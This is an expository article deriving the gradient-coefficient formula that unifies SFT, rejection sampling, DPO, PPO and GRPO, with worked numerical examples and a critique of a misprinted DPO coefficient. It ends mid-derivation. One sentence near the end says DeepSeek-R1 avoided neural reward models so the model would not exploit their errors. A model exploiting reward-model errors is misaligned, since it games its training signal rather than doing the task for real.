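# The gradient-coefficient framework for SFT, rejection sampling, DPO, PPO and GRPO

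## From a training loss to a weight on each token

The gradient-coefficient framework expresses the main methods for training a language model after pretraining as one formula. Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into a system that answers questions, follows instructions or solves mathematics problems. The main post-training methods include supervised fine-tuning (SFT), rejection sampling, direct preference optimization (DPO), proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, put all five into this formula.

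The formula covers all five methods because each one changes the model by the same kind of step. It takes a token from a training answer, computes the direction in which to change the parameters to make that token more likely, and moves them along that direction or against it by an amount that depends on the method.

The gradients of SFT and reinforcement learning are both sums over single tokens, so the two methods must differ in where the responses come from and in the number that multiplies each token's gradient. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, describes the difference in the usual way: SFT updates the model token by token towards particular text, while reinforcement learning tunes whole responses and also shows the model which responses to avoid. That description is right about how the two methods score a response.

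### The gradient of one token

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Write $q$ for a prompt, $o=(o_1,\dots,o_T)$ for an answer of $T$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. The probability of the answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities,

$$\pi_\theta(o\mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t}),$$

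where $o_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of an answer's log-probability is therefore the sum of its tokens' log-probability gradients.

For each token $v$ in the vocabulary the last layer of the model outputs a number, the logit $z_v$. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, $\pi(v)=e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$, so that a token $a$ has log-probability $z_a-\log\sum_u e^{z_u}$. Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

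$$\frac{\partial \log\pi(a)}{\partial z_v}=\begin{cases}1-\pi(a) & \text{if } v=a\\ -\pi(v) & \text{if } v\neq a.\end{cases}$$

The chain rule carries these values back to the parameters. A token with probability 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01 on its own logit, while a token with probability 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. This fits the finding in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) that unlikely tokens produce disproportionately large gradients and dominate the updates. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives the same two cases with an extra factor $\pi(a)$, because its loss contains the probability itself instead of its logarithm. The extra factor leaves the signs unchanged but makes the push on a rare token shrink towards zero.

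The gradient coefficient is the number that multiplies this vector in an update. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and suppose the training answer contains B. The gradient on the three logits is $(-0.6,\ 0.7,\ -0.1)$. One step of size 1, taken directly on the logits, has these results:

| Coefficient on B | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
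| +1 | 0.322 | 0.590 | 0.088 |
| −1 | 0.808 | 0.110 | 0.082 |

In the bottom row, C lost probability even though it wasn't penalized. A gained everything that B and C lost. If the step had only lowered B's logit, A and C would both have grown and kept their ratio of 6 to 1. But a negative coefficient also raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. A's logit rises by 0.6 and C's by 0.1, so their ratio grows to almost 10 to 1. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, in a single step on the logits, a stronger penalty lowers the penalized token's probability further, and the distribution over the remaining tokens never becomes more even.

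Whether an unpenalized token gains or loses probability depends on which token is penalized. For a small step that penalizes token $a$, another token $v$ gains only if $\pi(v)+\pi(a)$ exceeds $\sum_u\pi(u)^2$, which is 0.46 here. Penalizing A, the most likely token, raises B to 0.441 and C to 0.120. If C is penalized instead, B falls to 0.263 and A rises to 0.710. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and notes that it gets worse the less likely the penalized token already was.

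Zhu and colleagues describe negative coefficients more favourably, as redistributing probability towards other plausible candidates according to the probabilities the model already assigns. Both descriptions follow from the same derivative. A model that samples its own answers mostly draws likely tokens, so many of the penalties fall on those tokens and free up probability for the alternatives. A bad answer from another source may consist of tokens the model would hardly ever produce, and penalising those tokens causes severe squeezing.

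*SPS* (2026) extends the argument from tokens to whole answers, concluding that penalizing an improbable answer concentrates probability on the most probable one. This assumes that every possible answer has an independent score. But real answers share tokens and all contexts share parameters, so an update also changes probabilities in ways that no calculation on a single set of logits can predict.

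### Where reinforcement learning gets the same gradient

SFT trains on demonstrations, that is, answers supplied for the model to imitate, and maximizes their average log-probability. For a fixed collection $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts and demonstrations the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{SFT}}=\mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\Big].$$

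Every token of every demonstration counts the same. The derivation is a single step, since the collection does not change when the parameters do.

Reinforcement learning lacks that convenience. It starts from a reward function $r(q,o)$, which scores an answer and may be a correctness rule, a learned reward model or a person's choice. The aim is a high average reward over the answers that the model itself produces:

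$$J(\theta)=\sum_o \pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,r(q,o),\qquad \nabla_\theta J=\sum_o \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,r(q,o).$$

There are far too many possible answers to add up, and sampling does not help yet, because $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$ is not a probability distribution from which anyone could sample. The log-derivative trick removes the obstacle. By the chain rule $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, hence $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and substituting gives

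$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_o\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,r(q,o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(q,o)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\Big].$$

The expression is now weighted by the probability $\pi_\theta$ again, so an average over sampled answers estimates it. It is called the policy gradient, where "policy" means the model that produces the answers. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced REINFORCE, which applies the policy gradient directly by sampling an answer, scoring it, and multiplying the gradient of its log-probability by the score. This doesn't require the derivative of the reward, so the reward can come from a program that only checks a final answer against a key.

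Put the two gradients side by side and the sum over tokens is identical. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the policy gradient is the SFT gradient on the model's own correct answers, with wrong answers contributing nothing. The reward does belong to the whole response, as in Lambert's contrast, but it reaches the parameters as one number copied onto every token. (Many implementations also divide the sum by the answer's length. Lambert points out that this division is common practice and not part of the formal derivation.)

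### Why a baseline costs nothing, and when it does

Sampled policy gradients are noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract a reference reward $b$, the baseline, and to use $r-b$, the advantage, as the multiplier. The baseline may depend on the prompt but not on the answer that happened to come up. Its contribution to the expected gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big]=b\sum_o\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(o\mid q)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_o\pi_\theta(o\mid q)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

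Probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the sum has no gradient.

In the three-token model, subtracting a baseline reduces the variance of the push on B's logit without changing its expected value. Suppose an answer is a single token, with reward 1 for B and 0 for A and C. Without a baseline, the expected push on B's logit is $0.3\times0.7=0.21$, but seven samples in ten give no push. Subtracting the success rate, 0.3, gives B a coefficient of 0.7 and A and C a coefficient of −0.3. The expected push is still 0.21, but its variance falls from 0.103 to 0.034. The coefficient on wrong answers changes from zero to negative while the objective stays the same, so the sign of a single coefficient is weak evidence about what a method optimizes.

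A baseline can come from the other answers to the same prompt. Lambert's *Lecture 3* works through four answers with rewards of 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. Subtracting the average reward of the other three answers from each reward gives advantages of 0.333, −0.333, 0.067 and −0.067. The model learns to produce the fourth answer slightly less often, even though its reward was positive. Including each answer's own reward in the average would shrink every advantage by a quarter without changing its sign.

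The proof assumes that the answers are sampled from $\pi_\theta$, which is not true of SFT. Subtracting 0.5 from the weight of every demonstration token halves the gradient, and subtracting 1 stops training. Giving every answer in a fixed set of demonstrations a weight of 1 is SFT, and the model learns to imitate them. If the answers are instead freshly sampled from the model, the same weight makes the expected gradient of the summed log-probability zero, so the model learns nothing on average.

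### Old samples, the reference model and KL divergence

On-policy data are answers sampled from the current version of the model being trained. Offline data are answers fixed before training, whether people, another model or an earlier checkpoint wrote them. Some data fall between the two. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so a training run may take several gradient steps on one batch, and after the first step the current model differs slightly from the one that produced the batch.

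The importance ratio corrects for the difference between the current model and the model that sampled the answer. It is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the sampling model, $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})/\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})$. If a token's probability has risen from 0.30 at sampling time to 0.36 now, its ratio is 1.2 and its gradient is multiplied by 1.2. An exact correction for a whole answer would multiply the ratios of all its tokens, but this product can quickly become extreme. For a thousand tokens with a ratio of 1.01 each, it is about 21,000. PPO and GRPO instead apply each token's ratio separately and clip it.

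Another frozen model often takes part in training, and Lambert warns against confusing it with the sampler. The reference model is usually the SFT checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started. The sampler moves forward every batch or every few steps, whereas the reference model stays put for the whole run in Lambert's account, so that the trained model cannot drift into degenerate text that happens to score well. Drift needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

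$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric because the average runs over $P$ alone. Suppose the reference model has the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from before, and the trained model always produces A. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\log(1/0.6)\approx0.51$, which is a modest penalty because A is also likely under the reference model. In the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$ is infinite because the reference model sometimes produces B and the trained model never does.

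PPO and GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* describes them, penalize KL divergence in the first direction, from the trained model to the reference model, which they can estimate from the samples they generate during training. SFT minimizes KL divergence in the second direction, with the demonstrations in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, because maximizing the average log-probability of data from a distribution $P$ is the same as minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(P\|\pi_\theta)$. SFT therefore heavily penalizes a model for giving very low probability to anything in the demonstrations.

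### The five methods

SFT fine-tunes a pretrained model on answers that people have selected. Neither a reward nor a sample from the model enters the training.

Rejection sampling fine-tunes a model on its own answers instead of human ones. It samples answers to each question and keeps only those with a correct result. The offline version samples from the frozen SFT model, and the online version samples from the current model.

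DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and discourages the model from drifting from a reference model. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes DPO as treating alignment as classification on preference data, without a separate reward model or PPO loop.

PPO samples answers from the current model, scores them, and trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward still to come at each token. This prediction is the baseline. A KL penalty in the reward keeps the model close to the reference model.

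GRPO drops the value model, which is typically about as large as the trained model and so takes a lot of memory and compute. Instead, it samples a group of answers to each prompt (64 in the *DeepSeekMath* run) and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

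## The 2024 DeepSeekMath formula and its six methods

*DeepSeekMath* arrives at six methods because it lists offline and online rejection sampling separately. For a training method $\mathcal{A}$ it writes the gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\mathcal A}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}GC_{\mathcal A}(q,o,t,\pi_{rf})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\Big].$$

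The data source $\mathcal D$ supplies the prompts and answers, and the reward function $\pi_{rf}$ scores the answers. The algorithm $\mathcal A$ turns answers and scores into the gradient coefficient $GC$. The last factor, the log-probability gradient, is the same for every method.

The factor $1/|o|$ averages over the answer's $|o|$ tokens. If two answers have the same coefficient, a token in a 500-token answer counts a fifth as much as a token in a 100-token answer.

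All six methods take their prompts from the SFT collection. They differ in the answers and in the scoring:

| Method | Source of the answers | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | demonstrations | none |
| Offline rejection sampling | frozen SFT model | rule |
| DPO | frozen SFT model, in pairs | rule |
| Online rejection sampling | current model | rule |
| PPO | current model | reward model |
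| GRPO | current model, in groups | reward model |

"Rule" means a check of the final result, and "reward model" means a network trained to score answers. The cell for SFT is empty, but the appendix of *DeepSeekMath* treats human selection as the reward, since a person chose the demonstrations.

A small example lets us compare the coefficients. The model samples four answers to one prompt, and only the first is correct. In every method that uses rewards, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Training has just begun, so the current model, the sampling model and the reference model are all the same SFT checkpoint.

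### Older forms of the formula

Much of this formula is older than *DeepSeekMath*. Williams had already multiplied log-probability gradients by a reward in 1992. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), a paper on learning to control simulated robots, left the weight open:

$$g=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

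Here $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The weight $\Psi_t$ can be the total reward of an episode, the reward from step $t$ onwards, that reward minus a baseline, or the advantage. The choice affects how noisy the estimate is, but the objective is always a high expected reward.

If $\Psi_t$ is renamed $GC$, the 2015 formula is nearly identical to the one in *DeepSeekMath*. The 2015 formula takes the expectation over the policy's own behaviour, whereas *DeepSeekMath* allows any data source. Its formula can therefore cover SFT and DPO, but it loses the guarantee that following the gradient raises the expected reward, because both the coefficient and the data can be arbitrary.

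The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) adopts the *DeepSeekMath* formula and extends it to pretraining, where the data source is the text corpus and every token has a coefficient of 1.

### SFT and rejection sampling

SFT gives every token of a demonstration a coefficient of 1. In the example, SFT does not use the four sampled answers and trains on a demonstration for the same prompt.

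Offline rejection sampling applies the SFT objective to sampled answers and adds an indicator $\mathbb{I}(o)$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$J_{\text{RFT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim P_{\text{sft}},\,o\sim\pi_{\text{sft}}}\Big[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_t\mathbb{I}(o)\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $P_{\text{sft}}$ is the SFT collection. The sampler $\pi_{\text{sft}}$ is frozen and the correctness check has no parameters, so differentiation only puts a gradient sign in front of each logarithm, as it does for SFT. The coefficient is $\mathbb{I}(o)$, which is 1, 0, 0 and 0 for the four answers. A wrong answer has no direct effect on the update and loses probability only because the correct answer gains some.

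Online rejection sampling has the same coefficient but samples from $\pi_\theta$, and here the derivation needs more care. *DeepSeekMath* gives only the gradient. Wang and colleagues also give an objective, which they obtain by replacing $\pi_{\text{sft}}$ with $\pi_\theta$ in the offline one. But the sampler now changes with the parameters, and the full derivative of that objective has an extra term. Without the length factor it is

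$$\nabla_\theta\sum_o\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,\mathbb{I}(o)\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\mathbb{I}(o)\big(1+\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\Big].$$

The coefficient $1+\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)$ is negative whenever the answer's probability is below $1/e\approx0.37$. Almost every answer longer than a few tokens has a probability below that, so following the full derivative would make correct answers less likely.

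The coefficient $\mathbb{I}(o)$ is correct if the sampled answers are treated as a fixed data set during each step, as they are in online rejection sampling. Apart from the division by length, online rejection sampling is REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0.

Offline and online rejection sampling therefore share a coefficient, so the coefficient alone does not identify a method. They also share a data source at the first step. After that, the offline version keeps training on the one correct answer, while the online version draws four new answers, of which perhaps two are correct.

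### DPO and the error in its printed coefficient

DPO needs more algebra because its objective contains a reward that no separate model computes. The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the usual aim of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty: a high reward $r$, minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. The best possible policy for this aim has a closed form,

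$$\pi^*(o\mid q)=\frac{1}{Z(q)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid q)\,e^{r(q,o)/\beta},$$

where $Z(q)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(q,o)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(o\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid q)}+\beta\log Z(q).$$

$Z(q)$ sums over all possible answers, so nobody can compute it. But it is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. DPO then uses the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which a person prefers $o^+$ to $o^-$ with probability $\sigma(r^+-r^-)$. The sigmoid $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the trained model and maximizes the log-probability of the observed preferences.

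*DeepSeekMath* uses a version of this objective that averages over tokens. It maximizes $\log\sigma(h)$ with

$$h=\beta\Big(\frac{1}{|o^+|}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o^+_t\mid q,o^+_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^+_t\mid q,o^+_{<t})}-\frac{1}{|o^-|}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o^-_t\mid q,o^-_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^-_t\mid q,o^-_{<t})}\Big).$$

(In the second sum the paper prints the preceding tokens $o^-_{<t}$ where the token $o^-_t$ belongs, an obvious slip.)

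The derivative follows from the chain rule. The outer function contributes $\frac{d}{dh}\log\sigma(h)=1-\sigma(h)=\sigma(-h)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the terms in $\pi_\theta$ contribute to the gradient of $h$:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\sigma(h)=\beta\,\sigma(-h)\Big(\frac{1}{|o^+|}\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o^+_t\mid q,o^+_{<t})-\frac{1}{|o^-|}\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o^-_t\mid q,o^-_{<t})\Big).$$

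The coefficient is $+\beta\,\sigma(-h)$ on every token of the preferred answer and $-\beta\,\sigma(-h)$ on every token of the rejected one.

In the example, suppose DPO pairs the correct answer with one wrong answer and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the first step the trained model equals the reference model, so $h=0$ and $\sigma(-h)=0.5$. The coefficient is +0.05 for the correct answer, −0.05 for the wrong one, and 0 for the two answers outside the pair. If $h$ later reaches 2, the paired coefficients shrink to ±0.012. If the model instead shifts toward the wrong answer relative to the correct one, so that $h=-2$, they grow to ±0.088.

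*DeepSeekMath* prints a different coefficient:

$$GC_{\text{DPO}}(q,o,t)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o^-_t\mid q,o^-_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^-_t\mid q,o^-_{<t})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o^+_t\mid q,o^+_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^+_t\mid q,o^+_{<t})}\Big).$$

This formula differs from the derivative of the paper's own objective in two ways. It omits the factor $\beta$ in front of the sigmoid. Inside the sigmoid, it compares a single rejected token with the preferred token at the same position, whereas the derivative compares the two whole answers. If one answer has 150 tokens and the other 100, the shorter answer has no tokens to compare with the last 50 of the longer one, so the printed coefficient is undefined for them.

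An example with two-token answers shows the size of the error. Suppose training has changed the log-probabilities of the preferred tokens by +2 and 0, relative to the reference model, and those of both rejected tokens by −1. The average changes are 1 and −1, so $h=0.1\times2=0.2$ and the correct coefficient is $0.1\times\sigma(-0.2)=0.045$ at both positions. The printed formula gives 0.426 at the first position and 0.475 at the second.

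Derivations in other papers match this derivative. *Direct Preference Optimization* weights each pair by how incorrectly the implicit reward orders the two answers, scaled by $\beta$. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), which applies DPO to models that also process images, uses the same chain rule to obtain $\beta$ times a sigmoid of the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards. Wang and colleagues correct the coefficient without mentioning the correction, and note that it is constant within each answer.

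The missing $\beta$ matters little within a single DPO run, because a constant factor can be absorbed into the learning rate. It does matter when comparing methods, since the printed formula would give ±0.5 in the example instead of ±0.05. The token-level difference is more misleading because it suggests that DPO can distinguish good tokens from bad ones within an answer, which standard DPO cannot do. *GAW-PO* (2026) aims to add this ability by giving each rejected token a weight between 0 and 1, so that training penalizes some tokens less. A weight of 1 on every token gives standard DPO. The experiments in *DeepSeekMath* compare rejection sampling with GRPO, so the misprint does not affect their results.

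Averaging over tokens changes the method, because original DPO uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over tokens. For example, training might raise the log-probability of every token in a 200-token preferred answer by 0.01 and lower that of every token in a 200-token rejected answer by 0.01. The summed changes differ by 4, so with $\beta=0.1$ the original sigmoid falls from 0.5 to 0.401. The averaged changes differ by only 0.02, so the sigmoid falls only to 0.4995. With averages and the same $\beta$, the weight on a pair therefore hardly declines as the model learns it.

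If both answers have the same length, multiplying $\beta$ by that length restores the original gradient exactly. If the lengths differ, no single $\beta$ restores it. Because the general formula includes the factor $1/|o|$, original DPO requires the coefficient $\pm|o|\,\beta\,\sigma(-h)$, where $h$ now contains sums. Wang and colleagues keep the factor $1/|o|$ in their general formula and sums in their DPO objective, but omit the $|o|$ from their coefficient.

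### PPO

PPO maximizes a clipped objective,

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_t\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],$$

where $\rho_t$ is the importance ratio, $A_t$ the advantage and $\varepsilon$ a small number that limits how far the ratio may move. *DeepSeekMath* simplifies this by assuming a single update after each round of sampling. The model being updated is then still the model that produced the answers. Every ratio equals 1, which lies inside the permitted range, so the clipping does nothing.

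The ratio $\rho_t$ still has a gradient when it equals 1. The log-derivative trick gives $\nabla_\theta\rho_t=\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})$, which is the log-probability gradient when $\rho_t=1$, so the remaining coefficient is $A_t$.

PPO computes $A_t$ with the method from the 2015 paper, generalized advantage estimation. Let $V_t$ be the value model's prediction, just before token $t$, of the reward still to come. The prediction error at token $t$ is

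$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t,\qquad A_t=\sum_{l\geq0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards, and $\lambda$ controls how much later prediction errors count towards the current token. The reward $r_t$ is usually zero until the last token, apart from a KL penalty of $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at each token. This penalty is zero at the start of training because $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same.

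Suppose the value model predicts 0.25, the share of correct answers, at every token of the four answers. Because the prediction never changes, with $\gamma=1$ the error is zero at every token except the last, where it is $1-0.25=0.75$ for the correct answer and $0-0.25=-0.25$ for a wrong one. If $\lambda$ is also 1, the sum at every token equals the final error, 0.75 in the correct answer and −0.25 in the wrong ones. A smaller $\lambda$ concentrates the credit near the end. With $\lambda=0.95$, a token ten places before the end of the correct answer gets 0.45, and a token a hundred places before the end gets 0.004.

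With a better value model, tokens within one answer get different coefficients. Suppose its prediction for the correct answer jumps from 0.25 to 0.8 when the language model writes the decisive equation. With $\lambda=1$, the tokens up to and including the one that causes the jump get 0.75, and the tokens after it get 0.2, because the prediction was already 0.8 by then. With $\lambda=0$, the token that causes the jump gets 0.55, the last token gets 0.2 and all others get 0.

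A value model lets PPO distinguish between tokens when the only reward comes at the end. This requires accurate predictions at every token, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that rewarding only the last token can make such a model hard to train.

Because $A_t$ depends on the rewards from token $t$ onwards, a KL penalty at one token also lowers the coefficients of the tokens before it.

### GRPO

GRPO replaces the value model with arithmetic on the group. For answer $i$ with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

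$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s_r$ their standard deviation. Every token of the answer gets the same value. The rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 have mean 0.25. Their population standard deviation, which divides the squared deviations by the group size $G$, is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$. The correct answer therefore gets $0.75/0.433=1.73$ and each wrong answer gets $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$.

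*DeepSeekMath* writes only "std" without specifying the divisor, while Wang and colleagues explicitly divide by $G$. Dividing by $G-1$ instead would give 1.5 and −0.5. For the group of 64 in the *DeepSeekMath* run, the two conventions differ by less than one per cent.

Wang and colleagues point out that GRPO's group baseline also has a forerunner in REINFORCE with the leave-one-out baseline, the method in Lambert's example. That method does not divide by a standard deviation, and it gives 1 and −0.33 here.

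GRPO adds its KL penalty directly to the objective, so the penalty doesn't enter the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence at each token as $x-\log x-1$, where $x=\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})/\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$. This estimate is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise.

Since $x$ has $\pi_\theta$ in its denominator, $\nabla_\theta x=-x\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ and $\nabla_\theta(-\log x)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. The gradient of the estimate is then $(1-x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Subtracting $\beta$ times this gradient gives the full coefficient:

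$$GC_{\text{GRPO}}(q,o_i,t)=\hat A_{i,t}+\beta\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}-1\Big).$$

At the first step the ratio is 1, so the second term is zero. Later the term pulls each token's probability back towards its value under the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* uses $\beta=0.04$, so a token that has become twice as likely as under the reference model gets an extra −0.02, and one that has become half as likely gets +0.04. These corrections are small next to 1.73 and −0.58. They become large only for tokens that training has made much less likely than under the reference model. A token at a hundredth of its reference probability gets an extra 3.96.

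*DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant called process supervision, in which a reward model scores every reasoning step. The method again normalizes the scores using the group's mean and standard deviation. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of all steps that end at or after it. If an answer has two steps with normalized scores of 1 and −0.5, the tokens of the first step get 0.5 and those of the second get −0.5. Process supervision can therefore encourage some tokens in an answer and discourage others without a value model.

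### Comparing the coefficients

For the four answers, at the first step, the methods assign these numbers to every token:

| Method | Coefficient | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 on demonstrations | not used | not used |
| Rejection sampling (offline or online) | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DPO (one pair, $\beta=0.1$) | $\pm\beta\,\sigma(-h)$ | +0.05 | −0.05 for the paired answer, 0 for the others |
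| PPO (constant value 0.25, $\gamma=\lambda=1$) | advantage | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO (population standard deviation) | normalized reward plus KL term | +1.73 | −0.58 |

GRPO's coefficients are 2.3 times PPO's, so on this one prompt the two methods would move the parameters in the same direction. DPO would too if it paired the correct answer with each of the three wrong ones and summed the results, which gives +0.15 for the correct answer and −0.05 for each wrong one. All three methods then weight the correct answer three times as heavily as a wrong one, with the opposite sign.

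The agreement does not last, because GRPO's divisor varies between prompts, DPO's sigmoid changes as the model learns each pair, and a trained value model does not predict 0.25 everywhere.

Rejection sampling never penalizes an answer, and PPO's coefficients here are those of rejection sampling minus 0.25. Subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the expected gradient when the answers come from the current model. So if all answers have the same length, online rejection sampling and this version of PPO have the same expected gradient and differ only in noise. When lengths vary, the expected gradients are no longer equal, because the factor $1/|o|$ makes the baseline's contribution $0.25/|o|$. This depends on the answer, so the proof that it averages to zero no longer applies.

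The general formula's notation also does not fully fit DPO and GRPO. It defines the coefficient as a function of one prompt, one answer, a position and a reward function. But in DPO, the correct answer's coefficient also depends on the wrong answer it is paired with, and in GRPO, an answer's coefficient depends on the rewards of the whole group. If a second answer in the group were correct, the coefficient of the first would fall from 1.73 to 1, even though that answer and its reward stayed the same. The data source for these methods therefore has to supply pairs or groups of answers.

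### What the derivations assume

Assuming one update per round of sampling removes the importance ratio and the clipping from both PPO and GRPO. Without this assumption, Wang and colleagues give PPO's coefficient as $c_t\,\rho_t\,A_t$, where $c_t$ is 0 for a clipped token and 1 otherwise. A token of the correct answer whose ratio has risen to 1.1 would then have a coefficient of $1.1\times0.75=0.825$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the same token at a ratio of 1.3 would be clipped, so its coefficient would be 0.

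The assumption holds for the GRPO run in *DeepSeekMath*, which makes a single update after each round. But the paper's GRPO pseudocode has an inner loop that allows several updates on the same answers, and large training runs often violate the assumption.

The reward column shows how *DeepSeekMath* set up each method, but the derivations don't require a particular kind of reward for any of them. For DPO, the appendix lists human preference as the usual source of reward and a rule as an option for mathematics. PPO and GRPO are listed with a reward model, but their coefficients need only a number for each answer. According to Wang and colleagues, the later DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training used GRPO with rule-based rewards and avoided neural reward models to keep the model from exploiting their errors.

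*DeepSeekMath* distinguishes GRPO from online rejection sampling by its ability to reinforce and penalize answers by varying amounts, according to the reward model's scores. Penalizing wrong answers is separate from varying the amounts. The penalty comes from subtracting the group's average, and it appears even in the four-answer example, where a plain rule scores the answers.

The varying amounts come from the reward model. If it scored the four answers 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, GRPO's coefficients would be 1.62, 0, −0.65 and −0.97, and GRPO would no longer treat the three wrong answers alike. In *DeepSeekMath*, even these graded scores depend on the rule, because the reward model's training data come from the same check of the final answer.

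## Unified gradient formulas of 2025 and 2026

*DeepSeekMath* puts everything that separates the methods, apart from their data and rewards, into a single number. Later papers took that number apart. Lan, in *From REINFORCE to Dr. GRPO*, connects the reinforcement-learning methods through the policy gradient. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, include SFT as well and split the coefficient into factors. Their unified policy gradient estimator is

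$$\text{grad}=\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}\;\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{den}}}\;\hat A\;\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta .$$

The mask $\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}$ is 0 for updates that look unsafe, which switches them off as PPO's clipping does, and 1 otherwise. $\hat A$ is the advantage. The likelihood gradient $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$ is the gradient of the probability rather than its logarithm. Lv and colleagues call the probability $\pi_{\text{den}}$ the "reference policy", but it is unrelated to the frozen reference model of DPO and GRPO, so "denominator" is a safer name.

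Because $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the estimator translates directly into a gradient coefficient:

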